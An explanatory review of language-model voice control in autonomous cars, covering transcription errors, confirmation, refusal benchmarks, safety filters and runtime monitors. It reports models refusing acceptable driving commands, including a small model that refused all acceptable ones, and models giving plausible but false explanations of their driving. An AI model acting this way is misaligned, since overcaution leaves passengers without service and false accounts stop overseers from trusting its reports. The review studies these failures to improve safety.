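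In one run, Whisper transcribed "You drive too aggressively" as "drive too aggressively", turning a complaint into something close to an order to drive aggressively. In another, it transcribed "I want to leave easily after the event" as ten words of Welsh. The language models often chose the right action despite such errors, even from the Welsh transcript. But when Whisper returned no text for "Slow down and move to the right lane", Claude Opus 4.5 chose a lane change to the left. A one-line rule against acting on an empty transcript would have prevented this. Feakins and colleagues present these cases to show that such failures happen, not to estimate how often.

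A crash in 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell a misunderstood request from a fault in carrying it out. Caixin's *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights Sparks Safety Debate* (2026) reports that a Lynk & Co car hit a motorway guardrail on 25 February 2026 after its voice system misinterpreted a request to turn off the reading lights and switched off the headlights. Global Times describes a problem with how the car's lights were linked, and reports that attempts to switch the headlights back on failed. If the system misunderstood the words, asking "Turn off the headlights?" would have exposed the mistake. If it understood them and the fault lay in the link between the lights, the driver would have said yes to "Turn off the reading lights?" and the headlights would still have gone off.

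### Repeating the request back

Braoui and colleagues' simulated taxi asks the passenger to confirm every request before acting on it. GPT-4.1-mini has to turn the passenger's words into one of three instructions and insert it into the question "You want me to [action], is this correct?" Once the passenger agrees, a program converts the instruction into a numerical command for the driving software.

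All 33 test outputs had the required form, including the only error, an offer to drive more carefully in reply to a request to stop. The test shows how often a passenger would need to object, but no passengers took part, so it doesn't show whether a passenger would notice the mistake.

On these figures, the taxi asks 33 questions to catch one error. The error also comes when a delay is dangerous, because a car at 50 km/h travels 56 metres during a four-second exchange. After anything that sounds like "stop", it would be safer for the taxi to start braking at once and ask about the details as it slows.

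The fixed form is also too vague for passengers to catch subtler failures. A passenger who says "I feel sick" would hear "You want me to drive more carefully, is this correct?" and probably agree, although the question doesn't mention braking, bends or speed. A more informative version would be "I'll brake earlier and take bends more slowly, which adds about two minutes." The passenger could then object to the interpretation, the strength of the change or the delay, but would have to listen to a longer sentence each time.

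### Asking only when the model is unsure

In robotics, *CLARA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2023) has the robot ask a question only when its language model seems uncertain. The system gives the model the same command 15 times, each time choosing different worked examples for the prompt and shuffling the list of objects in the scene. If the command is clear, the answers should stay much the same. If the command is "pick a block" and there are three blocks on the table, the model may choose yellow, then red, then blue.

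A program converts the key words of each answer into embeddings and measures the distance between each pair of answers. The average distance is the command's uncertainty. In the paper's three-answer example, the distances are 2.5, 1.7 and 2.3, so the uncertainty is about 2.2. The system treats a command as clear if its uncertainty is below a threshold, which the researchers set so that 80% of a sample of clear commands would pass. For other commands, the model first states whether the robot can do that kind of task. If it can, the model states what information is missing and asks the user for it. The system then adds the reply to the prompt and repeats the procedure.

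Park and colleagues tested this on 5,222 commands for cooking, cleaning and massage robots. Using InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, the system correctly classified 71% of them as clear, ambiguous or impossible, compared with 53% when the researchers asked the model directly to classify each one. In a simulation with blocks and bowls, asking one question raised the success rate on ambiguous commands by 39 percentage points. On a real robot, the system classified about 16 of 18 commands correctly.

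The threshold affects how often the system questions the user. At the 80% level, it will treat about one clear command in five as unclear and may ask an unnecessary question. It also failed to flag "Cook something delicious for me" as unclear, because the command scored 1.22 against a threshold of 1.24. A lower threshold would have flagged it but led to more questions. Park and colleagues saw the same trade-off between models on the real robot. GPT-3.5 asked more questions than InstructGPT, including about clear commands, and gained more from the answers.

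For driving style, this method has a serious weakness: it measures only whether the model's answers agree with one another, so it misses errors they share. If all 15 answers to "drive more gently" lower the target speed, the uncertainty is zero and the car asks nothing, even if the passenger wanted softer braking at the same speed. Distances between words are also a poor measure of strength. It would be better to have the planner work out a ride for each answer and compare the rides. If peak braking varies only between 0.9 and 1.1 m/s², the difference is too small to ask about. If some rides are only slower and others only have softer braking, the car could usefully ask, "Slower, or just softer braking?"

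*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compared people with language models in a joint building task. The people hardly ever asked about ambiguous wording. They acted on their best guess and corrected it later, sometimes checking with a quick "like that?", whereas the language models tended to ask at once. In *Open-Ended Instruction Realization with LLM-Enabled Multi-Planner Scheduling in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the language model instead uses the traffic situation to settle ambiguities. This should work for "go round him" when there is only one slow vehicle ahead, but the model can't tell from the traffic how softly someone wants to brake.

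Whether the car should act or ask first depends on how much harm a wrong guess could do. If the car softens its braking too much, the passenger loses only a few seconds and can complain, so the car can act first and briefly say what it has changed. It should ask before increasing speed or shortening headway, because a mistake reduces the safety margin before anyone can correct it. If the car asks every time, however, passengers who have said yes to 32 correct restatements of their requests may also say yes to a wrong one.

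### Refusing the right requests

A system can err by carrying out a request it should refuse or by refusing one it should carry out. *From Intent to Action* (Afroze, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on 202 in-car situations, each requiring the model to choose one of seven responses: carry out the command, refuse, ask for clarification, ask for confirmation, leave the action to the driver, treat the situation as an emergency, or report that the car lacks the function. The right response depended on the situation as well as the words. A request for a new cabin temperature needs no further check, but a passenger's request to unlock all the doors of a parked car needs confirmation.

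| Model | Right response | Wrongly carried out (of 161) | Failed to ask for clarification (of 20) | Acceptable commands refused (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.1% | 6 | 14 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.4% | 22 | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemini Flash | 88.1% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The smallest model wrongly carried out fewer commands than the next larger model, mainly because it refused so many commands overall. When the researchers replaced their detailed rules with a general instruction to be safe, it refused all 41 acceptable commands. It also carried out no forbidden ones, so a test that counts only dangerous mistakes would have given it a perfect score.

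Refusing a request can also be dangerous. In Feakins and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo responded to "Stop here please" with a message that it couldn't help with that request.

Afroze and colleagues derived the correct responses from the same rules they gave the models, so the scores measure how well a model applies those rules. The situations mostly concern functions such as doors and driver assistance. The models received perfect transcripts, but a real system would also have to handle Whisper's transcription errors.

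### Jev-AD: four questions for every command

Qu and colleagues built a similar decision into their driving system, Jev-AD. When the passenger speaks, the model Jev answers four questions about the command in a single call:

| Question | Answer | What the system does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Does it explicitly ask the car to hit something, harm people or break a traffic law? | Probability of "yes" | Refuses at 0.8 or above, holds the command for clarification from 0.2 up to 0.8 |
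| Is it unrelated to driving? | Probability of "yes" | Ignores it at 0.5 or above |
| How aggressively should the car drive? | Score from 0 ("stop") to 4 ("as fast as possible") | Sets the style |
| Which manoeuvre does it request? | None, stop, move left, move right, or let a merging vehicle in | Sets the manoeuvre |

The system carries out every command that it doesn't refuse, hold for clarification or ignore. For example, it held "Stay glued to the bumper of the car ahead so nobody cuts in". In the experiments, however, the car never asked passengers to clarify held commands. It just didn't carry out those commands, so nobody has tested the step where the passenger explains.

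Qu and colleagues tested the questions on 138 English and Chinese commands. Jev refused or held all 23 unsafe commands and none of the 105 safe ones. It held three of the ten borderline commands and refused none. GPT-6-luna also stopped every unsafe command, but it stopped 4.1% of the safe ones too. It changed its answer between repeated calls for 8.7% of commands, while Jev's answers never changed. These results are excellent, but the sample of unsafe commands is small, and a system that missed one in ten unsafe commands on average would still catch all 23 about 9% of the time.

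### Predicting the result of each action

A normally acceptable command can be dangerous at a particular moment. Jev-AD checks for this by predicting the outcome of each possible action. Every half second, a small language model reads a text list of the recent positions and speeds of the car and up to eight nearby vehicles. For each action (move left, move right, speed up, slow down, carry on), it predicts how all these vehicles would accelerate and steer over the next two seconds. Ordinary code converts these predictions into paths and calculates whether the car would collide, its minimum time to collision, and its final lane and speed.

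Jev receives the prediction results as short phrases, such as a warning of a collision within 1.5 seconds, together with the passenger's command. Its instructions are to avoid actions marked as dangerous if a safe one is available, and to choose the safe action that best fits the request. In one case from recorded traffic, the passenger asked to move left while another car was approaching in that lane. Jev-AD waited 1.5 seconds and then changed lanes. A version without predictions moved at once and collided.

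In simulated merging, the predictions cut collisions from 130 to 12 in 500 runs (26.0% to 2.4%), counting each automated car separately. Even a crude prediction, in which most other vehicles keep their speed and direction, cut the rate to 2.8%, so having a prediction evidently matters more than how it is made. Eight of the 12 remaining collisions involved a car trapped near the end of the ramp, where every action already looked dangerous. The rule against dangerous actions is only an instruction, and Jev broke it in 1.3% of decisions where it had a safe option.

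The predictions can show that a way of carrying out a request is dangerous, but not that Jev misread the request. If Jev takes "gently" to mean "slowly", every predicted result may still be safe.

### "Intent achieved" and the meaning of gentle

In tests of 24 commands in 20 scenes, Jev-AD achieved the passenger's intent in 93% of trials. After a request to drive faster or slower, the car's mean speed had to differ by at least 2 m/s from its mean speed with no request, and after a request to slow down the car also had to keep moving. After a request to stop, the car had to end below 1 m/s. The system had to refuse unsafe requests. A negated request such as "Don't drive too fast" counted as achieved if the car did not do what the words literally suggest, so a car could pass all seven negated requests by ignoring them.

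In most failures, the car changed speed by too little or too much, either speeding up by less than 2 m/s or slowing almost to a standstill. The four questions did help. When the researchers passed on only the passenger's own words in a smaller test, the success rate dropped from 90% to 65%.

The main collision test included the request "Please drive gently, I get carsick easily". The percentages below follow from the mean speeds that Qu and colleagues report for several systems:

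| System | Mean speed, no request (m/s) | Mean speed, "gently" (m/s) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| KoMA agent, an earlier text-reasoning driver | 20.1 | 17.6 | 12% |
| GPT-6-luna with predictions | 19.2 | 13.4 | 30% |
| Jev-AD | 19.2 | 12.0 | 38% |
| Jev with a scene description, no predictions | 20.1 | 8.8 | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini with predictions | 25.0 | 10.2 | 59% |

The same command produced average speeds between 32 and 63 km/h. The comparison is rough because collisions ended some runs early and the KoMA agent drove in only 30 of the 50 scenes. But GPT-6-luna, Jev-AD and GPT-4o-mini all received Jev's interpretation of the command and the same kind of predictions, and differed only in which model chose the actions. Their speed reductions still ranged from 30% to 59%, so models given the same interpretation of a request can differ in how strongly they apply it.

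None of these systems measured whether the ride was gentle. Qu and colleagues do not report acceleration or jerk, and their test of intent uses only mean speed to decide whether the car drove slower. A car could therefore pass by braking sharply to a lower speed, and would fail if it halved its braking but kept the same mean speed.

The design leads to this result. The scale for aggressiveness runs from stopping to going as fast as possible, so the system can only make a ride gentler by making it slower. Jev also receives the passenger's original words, including the remark about carsickness, but it can't choose how hard to brake. In the tests with recorded traffic, the carsick passenger's request lowered the mean speed by 44%, and each decision to slow down meant braking at 5 m/s² for half a second, more than twice the level that people in the comfort experiments called terrible.

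The simulation also limits the safety results. The simulator gave the car the exact position of every vehicle, and in the simulated merge the two automated cars also shared their target speeds. No passengers took part, and each merging run lasted at most ten seconds, far too short for anyone to become carsick.

### When the description is better than the driving

In the earlier example, Martinez-Baselga and colleagues' system told the dizzy passenger there would be no sudden acceleration, but the simulated merge had slightly more acceleration than the normal one. The language model writes both the description and the settings, so the description is a prediction of what the settings will do. The planner never uses the description, and nothing in the procedure compares it with the settings.

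Braoui and colleagues' taxi has a second language model that checks for conflicts during the drive. It receives the request, the current action and a summary of the traffic, and decides whether the passenger needs an explanation. Its instructions call for one only when the car departs from the request for a clear safety reason. They don't call for one when the car brakes harshly without such a reason after a request for comfort, although a passenger would want to know about that failure.

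The explanations can also sound plausible but be wrong. In one example, the taxi accelerated during a comfortable ride, and the explanation given was "to smoothly merge with traffic ahead". The simulated street had a single lane in each direction, so the car had no lane to merge into.

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) measured how often this kind of mismatch occurs. They collected 150 pairs of statements and planned paths from Alpamayo 1.5, the VLA described earlier, and judged them by hand. A third of the statements were unreliable, mostly because they referred to something that was not there, such as a vehicle ahead that was in the next lane. Of the 100 reliable statements, 26 did not match the path, as when a statement described a lane change but the planned path stayed in the lane. About 27% of the mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with 3% of the matching ones.

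They then built automatic monitors to find the mismatches before the car carries out the plan. A language model compares the statement with the planned positions, speeds and accelerations. It raised many false alarms when given only these figures, because a car following a bend looks as if it is moving sideways. When the researchers added the car's distance from the centre of its lane, the best model found 21 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged four of the 74 matching paths.

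This is the most useful runtime check so far for driving models, but it compares the path with the model's own statement, not with the passenger's request. If the model misreads the request, states the wrong manoeuvre and then carries it out, the monitor does not detect the error. The check also covers manoeuvres but not driving style. Even "keep distance" caused errors, because the monitor had no data on the gap to the vehicle ahead.

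Some checks from robotics compare actions more directly with the user's words. In *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (2026), a robot's model proposes several actions for several rewordings of the instruction, and a second network scores each combination and picks the best. *Do What You Say* (2025) generates several action sequences for one written step and uses GPT-4o to judge from images whether the result matches the step. Images can show whether a cup is on the shelf, but a driving version would need to check accelerations to tell whether a car braked gently.

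Checking that an instruction changes the model's output is also not enough, because the model may still fail to do what was asked. Chen and colleagues found that removing the instruction moved SimLingo's predicted path by 2.5 metres on average, yet the model failed at least one request in half of their pairs of opposite requests.

With an optimising planner, engineers could use a simpler check before the car acts: run the planner on the same scene with the old and new settings, then compare peak braking, jerk and headway in the two plans. If the plans are practically the same, the new settings won't do what the passenger asked, however convincing the description of them is. This would catch many changes that are the wrong strength or have no effect, without asking the passenger another question. It can't catch problems that arise after planning, such as a controller following a smooth plan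 jerkily.

### Measuring the ride afterwards

Only the recorded motion shows whether the car followed its plan. Rothenhäusler and colleagues calculate acceleration along the road from the change in speed at the rear axle, and sideways acceleration by multiplying the rear-axle speed by the rate at which the car turns. A car that slows from 10.00 to 9.85 m/s in a tenth of a second is braking at 1.5 m/s². A car moving at 12 m/s and turning at 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) per second has a sideways acceleration of 1.2 m/s².

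Jerk needs more care because an error of 1 centimetre per second in one speed reading throws off the calculated acceleration by 0.1 m/s² and the jerk by up to 2 m/s³, twice the limit in the earlier criterion for "more gently". This is another reason that criterion smooths the recording over one second.

*Language2Drive* checks driving in this way during each run, but it uses criteria that the researchers wrote in advance for each request. On the road, the system has to choose a criterion when the passenger speaks, preferably from a list engineers have prepared, so that the criterion doesn't repeat the language model's misreading of the request.

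Passengers can also be dissatisfied with a ride that does well on every measurement. In one of Mo and colleagues' simulated cases, learning new weights lowered the car's acceleration and the passenger's sickness score, but the car also became slower and the passenger's average emotion score fell from 15.8 to 15.1. The passenger was simulated with a formula, but real passengers may well react in the same way, so the car needs their opinion as well as its own measurements.

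### Complaints and takeovers as evidence

A complaint is much more informative alongside a recording of the car's motion. A passenger might ask for a gentle ride and say a few minutes later, "It's still too rough." If peak braking has not fallen, the setting had no effect, and asking the passenger again what "gently" means would only annoy them. If it has fallen from 2.5 to 1.0 m/s², the car probably chose the wrong quantity to reduce, and it should ask whether the bends or the bumps are the problem.

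*Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025) combines the two in a single prompt. The language model receives the user's comments and measurements from the last run, then chooses from two or three fixed values for each of four parameters, including how far the car may stray from its path and how slippery the road probably is. It may change the permitted deviation only if the user clearly refers to it, which guards against reading too much into a vague complaint.

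Takeovers provide nonverbal evidence. Drivers took over less often with Talk2Drive than with a keyword program, but a takeover rate doesn't show what to change. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) used the details of each intervention instead. In a moving simulator, 43 people drove a winding country road with a system that controlled the speed. They could correct the system with the pedals or change its set speed with a lever.

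After each drive, the system adjusted its planned speed at the places where the driver had used the pedals. It began each adjustment somewhat earlier than the driver had, because people react late, and moved only halfway to the driver's speed, because they tend to overreact. If the plan was 60 km/h through a bend and the driver braked to 50, the next plan would be about 55. The share of driving time with a driver correction in effect fell from 54.7% to 23.0%, and average satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5. Everyone used the ordinary system first, so practice may explain part of the gain.

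The corrections applied only to particular places because earlier research had found that drivers intervene in some bends but not in similar ones. One takeover is therefore weak evidence that someone wants a gentler ride everywhere. The system also learned from accidental pedal presses, and affected drivers found it difficult and irritating to undo what it had learned. Schwager and colleagues recommend working out the reason for each intervention and learning only from interventions that a driver repeats.

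The drivers' most common criticism was that the system gave no reasons for the car's speed. The car could drive above or below the displayed speed because of something they had done on an earlier lap, which some found unsettling. Because of the missing explanations, several drivers gave the old system a higher overall rating even though they preferred the new one's speeds. A short message such as "Slower here because you braked last time" would have shown them what the car had learned and given them a chance to correct it.

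## Limits on what a request may change

A car may interpret a request correctly and still have to reject it or carry out only part of it. Requests such as "gently" and "hurry" express preferences, which the car may balance against other aims. For example, a passenger can accept a longer trip in return for softer braking. Avoiding collisions and obeying the speed limit are constraints, which the car must meet however much breaking them would benefit the passenger.

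As with hard braking, a penalty in the planner's cost function isn't enough to enforce a constraint. Suppose engineers enter the speed limit as a penalty of 2 points for every km/h above it, and a language model responds to "I'm late" by raising the penalty for slowness from 1 point per km/h to 3. The planner will now break the limit, because each extra km/h adds 2 points for speeding but removes 3 for slowness. If the limit is a hard constraint instead, the planner can't exceed it, whatever the penalties are.

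Passengers can still ask for more than a constraint requires, such as 90 km/h where the limit is 120.

### Emergency stops and speed limits

German traffic law requires drivers to stay far enough back to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SanDRA*, use this formula:

safe distance = *v*² ÷ 2*b* − *u*² ÷ 2*c* + *vt*

Here *v* is the car's speed and *b* its strongest braking, *u* and *c* are the same for the vehicle ahead, and *t* is the car's reaction time, 0.4 seconds in their tests. If both vehicles are travelling at 20 m/s, and the car can brake at 6 m/s² and the vehicle ahead at 8 m/s², the safe distance is 16 metres. If a request to drive gently limited the car to 1.0 m/s² even in an emergency, the safe distance would be 183 metres, and on a busy road other drivers would keep moving into the gap. A car can therefore limit itself to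 soft braking only when there is room, and must keep its full braking power for emergencies.

A passenger's request to hurry must not raise the speed limit the car follows, because much of the risk falls on other people, such as pedestrians, and the passenger can't accept it for them. Driving at 60 km/h instead of 50 saves one minute over 5 kilometres. If two cars at these speeds start braking at 6 m/s² at the same point, the slower one stops after 16 metres, where the faster one is still doing 33 km/h.

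Lin and colleagues' speed rule combines separate limits for the lane, the distance the car can see, the type of vehicle and its braking, so in fog the highest permitted speed may be lower than the number on the sign.

### Checking the settings

The simplest safeguard is a list of permitted ranges. Engineers give each setting a minimum and a maximum, and a program checks that the value proposed by the language model falls between them. If it doesn't, the program can reject the command, as Talk2Drive does with a target speed above the limit, or substitute the nearest permitted value. For example, if a passenger travelling at 100 km/h asks for 140 where the limit is 120, the car stays at 100 if the program rejects the command and speeds up to 120 if it substitutes the nearest permitted value.

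These checks are fast and easy to test, but a fixed range does not adjust to the situation. A bend with a radius of 100 metres produces 4 m/s² of sideways acceleration at 20 m/s. Tyres can provide that on a dry road but only about 3 m/s² on ice, so the car would slide off an icy road at a speed within the permitted range. Checking each value separately also misses dangerous combinations, such as the individually acceptable weights that led to the collision on the motorway ramp.

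### Checking each action

A safety filter predicts the result of the steering and acceleration the planner proposes, and allows the action only if it meets a safety condition. Otherwise, the filter makes the planner choose an acceptable action or substitutes one itself. Jev-AD also predicts consequences, but it passes them to a model that can proceed despite a warning, whereas it couldn't override a true safety filter.

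*Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, from November 2025, describes a filter that keeps a simulated car close to the centre of its lane on a slippery road. A language model converts the passenger's words into starting values:

| Starting value | Permitted choices |
|---|---|
| Greatest distance from the lane's centre | 3, 5 or 10 m |
| Road friction | 0.3 (icy), 0.5 (wet) or 0.9 (dry) |
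| Uncertainty of that friction value | 0.05 or 0.3 |
| Uncertainty of each friction measurement | 0.05 or 0.3 |

As the car drives, a program combines the assumed friction with measurements, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. Suppose the assumed friction is 0.9 because a passenger said the road is dry, but each measurement gives 0.35. If the assumed value and each measurement have an uncertainty of 0.3, the estimate falls to 0.40 after ten measurements. If the passenger sounded sure and the model chose an uncertainty of 0.05 for the assumed value, the estimate is still 0.78 after ten measurements.

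The filter then calculates the probability that the car will stay within the permitted distance over the next several seconds. It allows only actions that satisfy

rate of change of this probability ≥ −*a* × (probability − required probability)

where *a* is between 0 and 1. With a required probability of 90%, a current one of 95% and *a* set to 1, the probability may fall by at most 5 percentage points per second. At 90% it may not fall at all, and below that it has to rise. Model predictive control (MPC) chooses the best action that meets this condition.

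If the car starts above the required probability and every action meets the condition, the expected probability provably stays at or above the required level. This is an average over possible drives, so the probability may fall below that level in a particular drive. The proof also relies on the vehicle model and the friction estimate, and it doesn't guarantee that an acceptable action always exists. A 90% chance of staying within the limit is far too low for a public road, although engineers could set a higher one.

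The assumption of a safe start is demanding. The researchers classed only 37 of 108 combinations of roads and settings as feasible, because in the others every method they tried had a safety probability below 30%. In the feasible combinations, their filter kept the safety probability at the required level, with about the same speed as the other methods.

They also tested how the car responded to passengers' words on an icy road. In each cell, the first figure is for an aggressive request and the second for a conservative one. The paper gives no unit for speed, but it is presumably metres per second:

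| Language model | Mean speed | Mean distance from centre (m) | Time within 3 m of centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.17 → 7.73 | 0.78 → 0.55 | 99% → 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.43 → 6.92 | 0.90 → 0.39 | 99% → 96% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 8.52 → 7.17 | 0.87 → 0.43 | 100% → 100% |

The requests changed the driving, and the car almost always stayed within 3 metres. With the same three models and aggressive requests, a version of MPC without the filter stayed within that distance only 39 to 50% of the time. The conservative drive was slower and closer to the centre, but the researchers did not report acceleration or jerk, so it was not necessarily gentler.

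The system also coped when passengers wrongly said the icy road was dry. The friction estimate fell from between 0.82 and 0.90 to about 0.35, and the car stayed within 3 metres 94 to 100% of the time. On the next drive, two of the models started from a lower friction value, but DeepSeek-Chat started from 0.84 on average, even though it had the measurements from the first drive.

However, the permitted distance from the centre also comes from the passenger's words, and no measurement can correct it. One of the researchers' sample requests is "Reduce safety margin for faster results", and the model's instructions associate aggressive driving with a larger permitted distance. The passenger's preference can therefore loosen the constraint that is supposed to limit it. Even the strictest value, 3 metres, would allow the simulated car, which is 1.55 metres wide, to be completely outside an ordinary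 3.5-metre lane. The simulation had no other traffic, so leaving the lane could not cause a collision with another vehicle.

### Computing which positions the cars can reach

SanDRA checks a whole manoeuvre before the car begins it:

1. A program describes the scene and the passenger's command in text.
2. A language model ranks three pairs of actions. Each pair combines a choice of speed (keep, accelerate, decelerate or stop) with a choice of lane (stay, left or right).
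3. A program translates each pair into temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold always or eventually. "Accelerate" means that acceleration is always above 0.2 m/s².
4. The program adds traffic rules on safe distance, needless abrupt braking and the speed limit, which comes from road signs and similar data instead of the passenger's words.
5. It calculates the reachable set, meaning every position and speed the car could have at each moment under these conditions, and removes those that would overlap with another road user.
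6. If nothing remains at some moment, it rejects the pair and tries the next. If all three fail, the car follows a fail-safe trajectory, for example braking to a standstill.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s and can brake or accelerate at up to 6 m/s². One second later it will be 7 to 13 metres further ahead. If another vehicle could be anywhere from 9 metres onwards, "accelerate" is impossible, because it would take the car at least 10.1 metres ahead. "Decelerate" is still possible, because the car can end up between 7 and 9 metres ahead.

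The result depends on how the program predicts other vehicles. A most-likely prediction gives each vehicle a single path, so one travelling at 20 m/s is predicted to be 32 metres further on after 1.6 seconds. A set-based prediction covers everything the vehicle might do. If it could accelerate or brake at up to 12 m/s², it might be anywhere from 17 to 47 metres further on in that time.

Lin and colleagues use set-based predictions to guarantee that the car will not collide as long as other road users keep to the traffic rules and physical limits the system assumes. The guarantee also requires a fail-safe trajectory from the start and the positions of the other road users. If the sensors miss a pedestrian, the program won't remove the pedestrian's position from the reachable set. Acceptance is weaker evidence than rejection because the calculation uses a simplified car that can make some movements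 a real one can't, so the planner still has to find a drivable path.

In one test, the passenger told the car to "drive faster" as it approached a junction at 7.7 m/s. GPT-4o's first two choices were to move right while accelerating and to move right at the same speed, and SanDRA rejected both because either would cause a collision. The third choice, slowing down in the same lane, was physically safe, but the car was already going too fast to keep a safe distance without braking abruptly. With the traffic rules included, SanDRA rejected this choice too and brought the car to a standstill.

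The researchers also ran simulated motorway tests with the command "do not change lanes too often". They compared SanDRA with DiLu, an earlier driving system that uses a language model. Each version drove 90 runs of six seconds. The distances are averages over runs without a collision:

| System | Runs with a collision | Distance (m) | Steps of fail-safe braking | Steps meeting the abrupt-braking rule (of 30) |
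|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 23 | 105 | none | 19.6 |
| SanDRA, most-likely predictions | 18 | 102 | 7% | 20.6 |
| The same, with traffic rules | 1 | 75 | 25% | 26.8 |
| SanDRA, set-based predictions | 0 | 96 | 6% | 14.7 |
| The same, with traffic rules | 0 | 76 | 26% | 24.2 |

Set-based predictions clearly made the car safer, although the 90 runs total only nine minutes of driving and the simulated drivers followed a standard formula. Adding the traffic rules cut the distance driven by about a fifth, mainly because many runs began with the car too close to the vehicle ahead, so it had to brake hard immediately. The car would probably brake less often if it started from a safe distance. The check took only 0.03 seconds on average, compared with 5.6 seconds for GPT-4o.

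### Does a filter make misreading harmless?

Even with a filter that stops every dangerous action, the language model still needs to understand the passenger, because most misreadings produce driving that is safe but unwelcome. SanDRA allows acceleration of up to 6 m/s² along the road and 4 m/s² sideways, whereas riders in the comfort experiments accepted roughly 1 m/s² in either direction. "Accelerate" covers everything from 0.2 to 6 m/s². If the model takes "gently" to mean "briskly", the filter will usually not intervene.

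Safe driving can still be very uncomfortable. The version with set-based predictions and no traffic rules had no collisions, yet it met the rule against needless abrupt braking in only about half of the time steps. Adding the rule helped, but Lin and colleagues count fail-safe braking as justified, so a passenger could still feel sick in a car that follows the rule.

The safe-distance formula allows a gap of 16 metres at 72 km/h, which may frighten a nervous passenger. If the car mishears "don't stop here" as "stop here", it may stop safely but make the passenger miss a train.

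Misreading a request can also increase the risk of a crash, because the car then relies more on the filter. Suppose a filter misses one in 10,000 dangerous actions. If the planner proposes one such action an hour, the filter will miss one every 10,000 hours on average. If the model misreads a request as "hurry" and the planner proposes 20 an hour, the filter will miss one every 500 hours. These figures are invented, but safety varied with the command in Lin and colleagues' tests on 800 recorded city scenes, where GPT-4o's choices were safe most often when the command was to drive cautiously.

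The filter is most likely to miss a danger when its model of other road users is wrong, for example when someone runs a red light. A car that is already driving gently has more room to recover in these cases. A filter makes misreading a request less dangerous, but the car still has to check whether it understood the passenger.

### What Waymo and Tesla allow

Waymo keeps its robotaxis' voice assistant almost entirely separate from the driving. According to Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (July 2026), riders in its new Ojai vehicle can ask Google's Gemini assistant to change the cabin temperature or answer questions. They can also ask for the car to pull over, but Gemini doesn't otherwise control the car's movement or route, and it has no access to real-time driving data. Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (August 2026) confirms that the assistant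 is now in the cars and operates independently of the driving software.

A rider who asks Gemini for a gentler ride therefore can't get one, and Gemini couldn't measure whether the ride had become gentler. This restriction is the strictest of the safeguards, because a misread style request can't change the driving at all. Riders can still ask for a pullover, which they need because there is no driver in front to take over. AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* reports a fleet of about 300 Ojai vehicles in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco.

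On 18 June 2026, a Tesla owner asked to be able to talk to Grok, the chatbot in Tesla's cars, as they would to an Uber driver, with instructions such as "turn right here". Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that this would be available in "about 3 months or so", Teslarati reports. The owner's examples were about turns, drop-offs and parking, so the feature might not let passengers ask for softer braking.

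Grok could already add and edit navigation destinations, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *2025.44.25.1 Release Notes*. Electrek's *Tesla's 2026 Summer Update* lists phone calls, music, climate and the glovebox among its new abilities. Version 15 of Tesla's driving system, Full Self-Driving, began reaching early-access users in November 2026, about two months after Musk's target date. Nedelea's summary in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* mentions a new camera view, routes learned from other Teslas and better pothole detection, but no spoken driving commands. Some cars may have them, but by early December there was no public sign that Tesla had released the feature. Electrek had doubted the timetable because Musk had repeatedly moved the date for widespread unsupervised driving.

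Tesla drivers can choose a driving style without Grok. Version 14 of Full Self-Driving offered fixed profiles on the screen, ranging from "Sloth" to "Mad Max". Like the style tables described earlier, these profiles let engineers test each option in advance.

The two companies' cars also differ in whether a human supervises them. *FSD 15 ist da* (Schock, 2026) reports that customers' Teslas still have a driver for now, even though Musk says the same version runs in Tesla's robotaxis. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Deploy Robotaxi Built With Zeekr to Expand Public Rides* (2026) describes Ojai rides in California and Arizona without human supervision. Neither report settles who is legally the driver of a robotaxi, or who would be responsible if a passenger's spoken request contributed to a crash.
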